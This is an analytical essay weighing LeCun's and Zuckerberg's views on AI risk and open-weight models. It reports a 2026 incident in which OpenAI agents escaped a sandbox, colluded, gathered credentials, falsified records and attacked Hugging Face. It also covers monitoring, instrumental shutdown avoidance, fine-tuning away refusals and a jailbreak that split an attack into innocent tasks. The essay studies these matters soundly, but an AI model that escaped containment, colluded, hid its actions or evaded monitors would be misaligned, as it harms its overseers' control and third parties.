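The hundredfold drop is good evidence for LeCun. OpenAI achieved it by running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software, without changing the model itself. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this test, and behaviour that is a hundred times rarer will still turn up when so many run at once. The rise during training is evidence against him. OpenAI found that training rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone, and thinks this may have taught the model to do it again.

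METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its own investigation could not go that far because the scope OpenAI set excluded the effect of training, and METR could not run new tests on the main model. The obvious experiment would be to put that model, and versions of it with different training, into the same flawed sandbox with solvable and unsolvable tasks, then add an explicit order to stay inside. If the order stopped nearly all of them from leaving, LeCun's reading would be much more plausible.

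### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Long before the break-in, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence alone won't make AI want to dominate. They said humans want to dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI has no such history.

Critics usually accept all of this and reply with an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known. Suppose a system chooses its actions to make some goal as likely as possible. It will succeed with probability p if it keeps running and with a lower probability, q, if people switch it off. Avoiding being switched off therefore raises its chance of success by p − q, whatever the goal is. Money, computing power and access to other systems also raise p. A good enough planner would seek all these things as means to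 its goal, even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

The system would resist only if the gain, p − q, exceeded c, the penalty its objective attaches to resisting. LeCun's answer amounts to making c large. In a public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019, he said that competent designers would include terms in the objective to prevent such behaviour, and add more when they noticed new problems. Russell and others doubt that designers can foresee the problems or that a capable system would let them correct them. So the two sides agree more than they seem to about incentives, but disagree about how well people can control what a system is trained to avoid.

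Some of the July agents behaved as the theory predicts. OpenAI found that they stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them the goal of gaining power, and they were only trying to get a passing mark. But agents that volunteered for experiments that crashed their own runs showed no sign of a survival instinct. This is consistent with the theory, since an agent that serves a shared aim can have good reason to sacrifice itself, but it means the break-in provides no evidence that AI systems will resist being switched off. The evidence for that still comes from laboratory tests, such as the one in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism.

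### Stored knowledge and gradual progress

LeCun's second reason is that, outside coding and mathematics, language models mostly replay stored knowledge. According to Belshaw, he told the UN audience that self-improvement also hardly applies outside those two fields.

The mathematical exception has become very large. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge said that he had used Anthropic's Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. This result is consistent with LeCun's prediction about mathematics. But escaping a sandbox is a coding task, and OpenAI's agents did it by finding previously unknown software flaws. An AI system therefore doesn't need to be inventive in every field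 to escape the people who run it.

AI research also consists largely of coding and mathematics, with results that a computer can often score. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, calls it far less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis and expects models to automate it. If he is right, AI could improve itself without being creative in any field outside LeCun's two exceptions. Wang may be too confident, because researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. Large experiments take months and a great deal of compute, so a computer can't check ideas about AI as quickly as it checks a proof.

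LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports him saying that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training. A system that cannot maintain a power station or build a chip depends on people who can, and they could stop working for it. This dependence makes a permanent takeover much less plausible for now, but it doesn't limit what a system could do to hospitals, banks or governments through their computers.

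His third reason is the gradual progress he described in Seoul. Even if he is right, the abilities of many agents can add up unexpectedly. METR judged that the agents on the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. OpenAI had tested what each agent could do, but a large group of them could do more.

Gradual progress also helps only if people act on the early signs. In this case, an agent left the first note on 12 May. Agents reached the internet two weeks later, gained administrator rights over the shared service on 26 June, and crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI had eight weeks of increasingly serious warnings before the attack, and kept going. Zuckerberg has a plan for keeping people in charge of self-improving AI, but Wang, who works for him, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over self-improvement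 without constraints.

### Fixed objectives and guardrails

LeCun also thinks engineers can build AI that is safe by design. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an alternative to language models. Its core is a "world model", which predicts what would happen if the system took a given action. A cost module then scores the predicted result, and the system picks the actions with the lowest cost. Part of the cost module is fixed, so training can't change it. If T is the cost of failing at the task, G the cost of breaking a guardrail, and s the predicted result, the system minimises

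T(s) + G(s)

If G is large enough for every harmful result, the system would reject every harmful plan, however well the plan served the task. Designers would also know the system's objective, because they wrote it. With a language model they have to infer the objective from its behaviour, so the design would be an improvement if it worked.

AMI Labs is still developing such systems, and today's agents are built on language models. LeCun doesn't think language models can reliably predict the consequences of their actions, and he told the Seoul audience that nobody can make sure a system without this ability acts safely. So his own theory gives him a reason to worry about current agents.

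A fixed objective can also be the wrong one. OpenAI described a game-playing agent with a fixed objective of earning points, which it got by hitting targets along a race course. It learned to circle the same few targets forever instead of finishing the race. The harm G has to detect is usually less clear than a finishing line. A rule such as "Do not hurt anyone" works only if the world model recognises an injury when it predicts one, and it learns this from data and can learn it badly.

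The design is weaker when developers publish the weights, as LeCun wants. Training can't change the fixed part of the cost module, but someone with a copy of the system can edit it. LeCun's guardrails would protect the public from a system's mistakes only if its owner left them in place. Most owners probably would, since they wouldn't want an assistant that causes accidents.

### Safety as engineering

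LeCun compares AI with jet engines, which engineers made very safe through careful design and testing, without first working out a general theory of safety. Much of what OpenAI has reported fits this comparison. If its monitoring of agents' reasoning had been on, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all tests where its most capable models use tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

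Unlike an engine, an AI agent can search its test environment for a way out. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before July, but the agents got through by combining flaws that its testers hadn't found. As models get better at finding flaws, engineers learn less from a test that a model passes, because the model may have found weaknesses that they missed.

Aviation also became safe partly because independent investigators study each accident and publish what they find. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted AI companies to give investigators the same access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. METR had far less access, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Its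 team also admits it was aware that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

Engineers learned from jet crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* criticizes Zuckerberg for never explaining how he would deal with a harm that people can't correct by trial and error, and the same question applies to LeCun. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The comparison with jets holds for failures like the one in July, from which everyone recovered, but it assumes that people will also be able to learn from the worst failure.

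In September, the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what people had authorised it to do. By then, two months after the break-in, OpenAI was already training its models to stop safely and tightening its security.

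LeCun could reply that the engineering process worked, since the tests found a fault and the company held the model back. But a bad sandbox doesn't explain why a model oversteps its authority, so the decision to hold it back suggests that the July agents were not a one-off product of bad containment. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Either OpenAI fixed the fault within two months or it came to think that its safeguards were enough to contain it. The difference matters for open weights because a fix inside the model is copied along with the weights.

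### What a balance of power requires

Even if engineers can't keep every AI system under control, other systems might restrain the ones that fail. Zuckerberg's "balance of power" is meant to deal with rogue AI this way, and LeCun likewise expects well-behaved AI to police badly behaved AI. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values, as well as billions of personal agents. He accepts that some AI systems will set their own goals, which he thinks is not harmful in itself as long as people hold more power overall.

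Many AI systems can keep one another in check only if they fail independently, they do not collude, the defending systems have more resources than those that have gone wrong, and people still direct most of the systems.

Most of the protection from having many AI systems check one another depends on their failing independently. If five systems each miss 20% of dangerous behaviour, and their misses are independent, all five miss about one case in 3,125. If they instead share a blind spot that covers 5% of dangerous behaviour, all five miss at least one case in 20, over 150 times as many. A hundred more systems with the same blind spot would miss those cases too.

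Leading models have a lot in common. Developers train them on much the same public text and then reward them for completing tasks, and OpenAI's agents seem to have learned to cheat at that second stage. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, noted that models including Meta's had hacked other companies at least three times. So at least three rival laboratories have produced models with a similar fault. The political slant that Americans perceived in the models of eight companies also suggests that leading models are alike.

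Zuckerberg's other policies would make the systems more alike. He defends distillation, which can pass on a model's faults along with its skills. He also writes that companies copy one another's innovations "within months", which is good for competition but means that the laboratories he relies on to check one another keep adopting one another's methods. Open weights create some variety, since people can retrain a model for any purpose, but the many models derived from Qwen all started from the same family.

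Similar models can still catch one another's misbehavior. OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. The model found most of what METR was looking for but missed some of the falsified records. METR thinks this was mostly because the tampering was complicated, and does not suggest that the model was deliberately protecting similar models.

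### Whether the systems would collude

The break-in is the best available evidence on whether AI agents would collude, and it is discouraging. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and tried to keep them apart, but they found one another, divided up the work and developed rules for sharing it. Among the causes, OpenAI lists the agents' tendency to adopt goals from other agents. The agent that dropped its objections when it saw "GO" did this. Some agents had no budget left to finish their own tasks, and others recruited them for risky experiments.

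However, the agents were all OpenAI's, and most probably ran on the same internal model. Agents from different companies whose owners have opposed interests might have much less reason to help one another. A bank's agent gains nothing by joining an attack on the bank. But the July agents were not rewarded for helping one another either. They cooperated because a cheat that worked for one would work for all. Agents with different owners could share that kind of interest, for example in evading a monitoring system that watches them all.

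A few agents did what LeCun expects of good AI. They told the others that the attack was wrong, and some took destructive steps of their own to stop the transfer of private data, but they were too few to stop the attack. Perhaps better training would produce a larger minority, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from other agents without authority.

### Resources, races and who is in charge

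Hugging Face's response is the best evidence for a balance of power. Hugging Face, an independent organisation with its own defences, cut off the agents on 13 July, partly with the help of an open model, six days before OpenAI noticed what its own agents were doing. But it acted only after the agents had got in, and it could only block them from its own systems. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's network, and only OpenAI could switch them off.

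Most organisations are less well equipped than Hugging Face, a technology company with a security team, and Zuckerberg says that defenders must always have more power and resources than those they keep in check. He says a self-improving system could overturn that advantage, and his remedy requires several laboratories to reach self-improvement at about the same time. He describes a race that nobody can leave, because any laboratory that holds back will fall behind, and warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. The pressure to keep pace leaves laboratories less time to test their own models, let alone their rivals', which makes each system more likely to need the checks that competition is supposed to provide.

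Zuckerberg expects people to stay in charge because they won't adopt agents they don't trust. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, companies will have solved the problem of aligning those agents with individuals. This is only partly convincing, because users can see whether an agent booked the right flight but can't easily see what else it did in the process. OpenAI's staff missed agents falsifying records in their own test, and participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when an AI system made things up.

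Meta's proposed private mode would prevent the company from using its own computers for the kind of monitoring OpenAI now relies on. The monitoring could instead run inside the private system and warn only the user. This would protect privacy, but it would not alert the public to a user who ignored the warnings or had turned the monitoring off.

### When nobody can recall the weights

In July OpenAI ended the incident by stopping the tests and locking away the model's weights. Nobody could have done this if the weights had been public. Amodei told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that once a company releases a model this way, it is "entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026). Other AI systems would have to hold off every badly behaved copy for as long as anyone kept running one. Society has managed to live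 with computer viruses, which nobody can recall either and which defenders must also keep holding off. But a badly behaved AI could be harder to stop because, unlike a virus, it could look for a new way in when the first one fails.

OpenAI expects many other models, "including open-source ones", to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. If open-weight models still trail by six to seven months in cyber skills, this could happen in the first half of 2027. Some people who download these models will run thousands of agents on hard tasks without any monitoring, much as OpenAI did, and most of them will have fewer security staff to notice when something goes wrong.

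Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, attributes the attack on his company to engineers' mistakes and says that keeping powerful AI "behind closed doors" isn't a solution, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. The model that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype in a closed laboratory, which shows that loss of control can begin before any release and that withholding weights wouldn't remove the danger. The case for publishing weights, however, depends on how much danger publication adds, and the developer of this unreleased model could still shut it down.

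## How much open weights add to misuse

People who argue about premise 4, that open weights add little to misuse, often use different baselines. Some compare an open-weight model with a search engine, and others with a closed model whose developer refuses dangerous requests and monitors for abuse.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. It proposes a six-step method for assessing this risk, based on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies the steps to one kind of misuse at a time. The table follows one of the paper's examples, the use of AI to search software for flaws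 that an attacker could exploit.

| Step | What the analyst asks | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would use models to find flaws faster |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A lot; attackers have long had free tools that search for flaws automatically |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Companies layer their defences, run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws |
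| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | They knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded this way with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | How could defenders adapt? | They can build models into their own tools |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could fail? | Defenders might lose their better access to the best tools, or better models might favour attackers |

They judged the marginal risk low. Steps 2 and 3 keep an analyst from blaming a model for harm that was already happening, and step 5 has the analyst account for defenders' responses. But step 4 depends on what models could do at the time, so analysts have to redo it as models improve.

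Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't show by itself that open models add risk. It doesn't show that they add none either, so advocates who cite the paper as proof that the risk is low are overstating its findings. The method also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of or how to weigh risks against benefits.

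When the alternative is a closed model, the calculation is simple in outline. Let u be the help that an open-weight model gives an attacker, and s the share of attackers whom the safeguards on closed models would stop. The other attackers have a closed model to use either way, so publishing the weights adds about

s × u

Open weights would add nothing if closed models stopped nobody, and all of u if they stopped everyone. Premise 4 can therefore be true either because AI doesn't help attackers much or because closed models don't keep them out. LeCun mostly argues the former. Someone who thinks AI is very useful to criminals can still accept the premise if they think closed models are easy to trick.

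### Small additions that accumulate

Bengio and colleagues object that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. Suppose every developer publishes a model so long as it raises the risk of misuse by no more than 5% over what people can already download. Each release then raises the starting point from which the next developer measures. If 20 releases in a row each add the full 5%, the risk grows to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times its original level, even though each developer can truthfully report adding only 5%.

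OpenAI's decision about gpt-oss came close to this pattern. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. On most biology tests, another open model scored about as well, which helped OpenAI decide to release the model. The next developer could then count gpt-oss among the models people already had. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels "without any clear step change", and advised developers to look at a model's absolute risk too.

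Some open-weight developers now accept the objection. Z.ai, whose GLM models are among the strongest that anyone can download, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework acknowledges that small increases in risk can compound, and recommends that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the level at which a release becomes too risky.

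An advocate could reply that the risks of successive releases don't simply add up, because society adapts between them. Companies fix the flaws that last year's models could find, so part of the earlier risk disappears. This is a fair correction, but it holds only where defenders keep up. An advocate could also reply that if one developer held back, a rival would publish something similar within months. That may excuse the developer, but it doesn't help the argument for open weights, which depends on comparing a world where developers publish their weights with one where they don't. Advocates count the benefits of all open releases, including cheaper access and new competitors, so they also have to count the misuse from all of them.

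### Recipes and chips

LeCun argues that open weights would be of little use to attackers because making a biological weapon is far harder than following a recipe, and because attackers would need thousands of chips to do anything serious with AI.

The claim about chips is true of training. Kapoor and colleagues report that Meta used 3.3 million processor-hours to train the Llama 2 models, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. This is equivalent to running 2,000 processors for ten weeks, and today's leading models need far more. But someone who downloads a model avoids this expense and only has to run it.

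Even the largest open model runs on a handful of processors. Kimi K3 needs eight, which would cost $6,720 for a week at $5 an hour each. An attacker can also pay by the token. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with V4-Pro would cost about $1,200.

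Tse and colleagues accept a weaker version of LeCun's point. Serving and modifying the largest models takes expertise as well as hardware, so they expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which people with no special skills can then download and run.

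Chips still limit how much an attacker can do at once. A gang with one rented server can't run the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in its July test. LeCun's claim would hold for an attack on that scale, but many harmful attacks are much smaller.

### What a chatbot adds in a laboratory

LeCun's claim about recipes has better support. Practical biology depends on skills that people usually learn by doing and that are hard to teach through written instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots help beginners overcome this obstacle.

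The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in laboratories. The researchers told the participants what to achieve, but not how. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample had come from.

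Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without. People with chatbots also tended to get further before they failed.

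Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that a chatbot makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its headline result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots make no difference, though it is better evidence against a huge effect.

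The participants' experience supports LeCun. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because it shows people how to carry out the physical steps. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People who used the chatbots more didn't do better, and the group that had them lost confidence in them over the weeks. Models do much better on written tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, including questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests like these could not rule out real help to novices. The trial suggests that the tests overstated how much a beginner would gain.

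Hong and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off, so the participants had roughly what a person with an open model of similar ability would have. The trial therefore estimates u, the help that a model gives, but not s. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the result is probably a reasonable guide to what a beginner could do with the open models of early 2026, though it is a poor guide to stronger models such as Kimi K3.

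The trial also doesn't show how much a chatbot would help people with training. An experienced biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and so might gain more than a student does. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker in some respects, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials. But the task was harder in other ways, because they had only four hours of practice with chatbots beforehand, could use them only during sessions and had no specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

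Even the modest central estimate could matter. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills ten million people is one in a thousand, and open models multiply it by 1.4. That adds only 0.04 percentage points to the chance, but 4,000 expected deaths a year. If the starting chance is one in a million, the same multiplier adds four. Nobody knows the starting chance, so a multiplier that counts as "little" in premise 4 could be a minor nuisance or a serious danger.

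### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues asked instead what expert attackers could do with gpt-oss. They assumed a group that knew how to train models and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that group, they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. In a second round of training, they tried to make it as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and at breaking into computer systems.

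In biology, the altered model beat the other open models on most tests, though usually by a small margin. On a set of outside tests, it scored about three to five points higher than R1 with a browser. These comparisons probably exaggerate what gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same treatment. The altered model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI calls "High", at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

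The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. In five simulated networks, both it and the closed o3 failed every time unless the researchers gave them hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which specialist training didn't fix.

This test was stricter than the usual one, which only measures how often the published version refuses. However, its reassuring result is now out of date. A few weeks before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI had decided to treat another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models trail by less than a year, they have probably reached that level by now, and the 2025 test doesn't apply to them. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might become that capable if progress continued at a similar pace.

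### Cyberattacks

LeCun's point about recipes doesn't apply to computer crime, because an agent that can find a flaw in software can often exploit it without any physical work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested open models on 70 separate tasks, from exercises for people without security experience to problems that usually need ten years of it. It also tested them on simulated company networks, where the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself.

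On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it performed similarly to a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up. AISI gives less weight to the network comparison because it used only a few networks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and complied after a few repeated requests.

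AISI and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

| Test | Leading American closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32, in a simulated attack on a company network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

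K3 completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the model, so attacking a real network would be harder.

The table shows the best open model well behind what already exists, but this gap supports premise 4 less than it may seem to, because the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them that way. A criminal has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse his requests or get him reported and a weaker one that does neither. If the closed models' filters work, K3 could be the best hacking tool he can get, even though it is far behind the frontier. How much it adds depends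 on s.

The gap also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, in the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At a lag of four to seven months, an open model would have matched them between August and November. K3, published in late July, did not come close. AISI had cautioned that the lag it measured didn't predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps, so the recent past is a weak basis for either confidence or alarm.

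### Misuse on record

The best-known attack with AI as the main operator used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The attackers split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a security company on a defensive test.

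Advocates of open weights can fairly cite this case. The attackers presumably had open models available, including several from China, but chose a closed one whose provider could identify them. Its safeguards did not stop them from getting in. For that group at that time, s was close to zero and open weights added nothing.

Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the targets. Nobody could have done this if the group had run an open model on its own machines. Open models in 2026 can do much of what the group needed, so a spy agency that would have risked discovery in 2025 to get a capable model may no longer have to.

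The record of misuse is also biased, and would show more misuse of closed models even if criminals used open and closed models equally. Developers of closed models publish reports on the abuse they find. Nobody can do the same for open models, and a company that is attacked usually can't tell which model wrote the code. The reports Wallace and colleagues cite of attackers using existing models to write phishing messages and code for break-ins came from OpenAI, which was monitoring its own service.

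Özcan and colleagues observe that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that this isn't evidence of safety. It is at least weak evidence, because somebody would probably have tried a mass-casualty attack if the open models of 2024 had made one easy. We can infer much less about models only a few months old, since a serious attack takes time to prepare.

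In one area, sexual imagery, the evidence against premise 4 is strong. People have used open image generators to make large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent, and modified open models are the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. Kapoor and colleagues analysed both this example and the one about software flaws, and reached opposite verdicts on them. People already faked such images, first with photo-editing software and later with automated tools, one of which produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women through a messaging app. Open models let people adapt a generator to one particular person, and people with no skill can use the result. Developers of closed image generators can block such requests, so s is large here. Many of the open models run on a phone or laptop, and nobody can withdraw them.

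Defences against this abuse are limited. Social media platforms can remove the images, and model-hosting sites can remove versions made to produce them, but people can still share both privately. Closed services can also mark their images as artificial, but Tse and colleagues point out that users of an open model can run it without the marking or train the model not to add it. The same weakness helps people who make fake recordings for fraud or propaganda.

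Open models can make closed ones easier to misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares. The developer would be more likely to notice if attackers searched the closed model directly.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

People who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer built in. This is the main reason an open model can give an attacker nearly all the help it is capable of giving. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them grows with the model's size.

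Developers might avoid the problem by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They compiled a list of terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the strict version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In a gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

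The filtered models knew little about the dangerous topics and matched the unfiltered one on everything else the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them further on text about biological threats. The usual safeguards, which developers add after training, generally fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best other safeguard the researchers tried.

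These are good results for a cheap method, but they leave an attacker two options. The first is to supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant information, as a search tool would, the model could use it. Another kind of safeguard helped against this, but nothing they tried withstood extra training combined with supplied documents. The second option is to train the model for longer. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and an attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could afford more, if he could find enough text.

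Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of these models, and bigger models may be better at working out what was left out of their training data. But a follow-up paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found that filtering became more effective as models grew. It removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, and used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous kind.

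Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model worse at the unwanted subject. They alternated ordinary training, which adjusts the weights so that the model predicts its training text better, with adjustments in the opposite direction on medical text. To bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The models tested had at most about a billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the method works at the size of K3.

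Other results on filtering are less promising. Some laboratories publish specialised models trained on genetic and protein data instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover the abilities that filtering was meant to keep out of these models. Filtering only part of the data may have no effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and the model did as well on biology tests as a closed one trained on the full datasets. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but say researchers don't yet know which training material gives rise to which ability.

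Filtering also makes models less useful to honest users. Researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subjects because it resembles them, and a model that knows less about viruses is less useful to a hospital. A developer might accept this loss in biology, since most people never ask an assistant about the details of virology. The loss would be much harder to accept for hacking, which draws on the programming skill that customers pay for.

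K3 may be an accidental test of how well a model can hack with little training on attacks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 learned a lot about programming but missed much of the material on hacking. This is a guess that depends on American allegations about Moonshot's training. K3 still got through more than half of a simulated break-in on average, and once completed it.

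## Whether wide access favours defenders or attackers

Premise 5 is that wide access to capable models helps defenders at least as much as attackers. For example, a model that can get through half of a simulated company network can also be used to find what a real company needs to repair. Advocates need this premise more as open models improve, because it becomes harder to claim that a release adds little to misuse.

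### How the balance can shift

The balance of attack and defence refers to whether a widely held capability helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe it as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. In their view, the balance is specific to a kind of conflict, its actors and their aims. AI could therefore favour defenders in computing and attackers in biology, or protect a large bank while leaving a small clinic worse off.

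They argue that the balance can shift when both sides invest more, even if neither outspends the other. One of their models concerns software flaws that the people responsible for a program don't know about. Suppose the program has N such flaws. An attacker searches hard enough to find A of them, defenders search hard enough to find D, and each side finds flaws at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that defenders missed, and on average has

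A × (N − D) / N

of them. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attackers. Once defenders have found half of the flaws, more searching helps them instead. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. When armies are small, an attacker can break through gaps in the defender's line, but when they are large, the defender can hold the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence.

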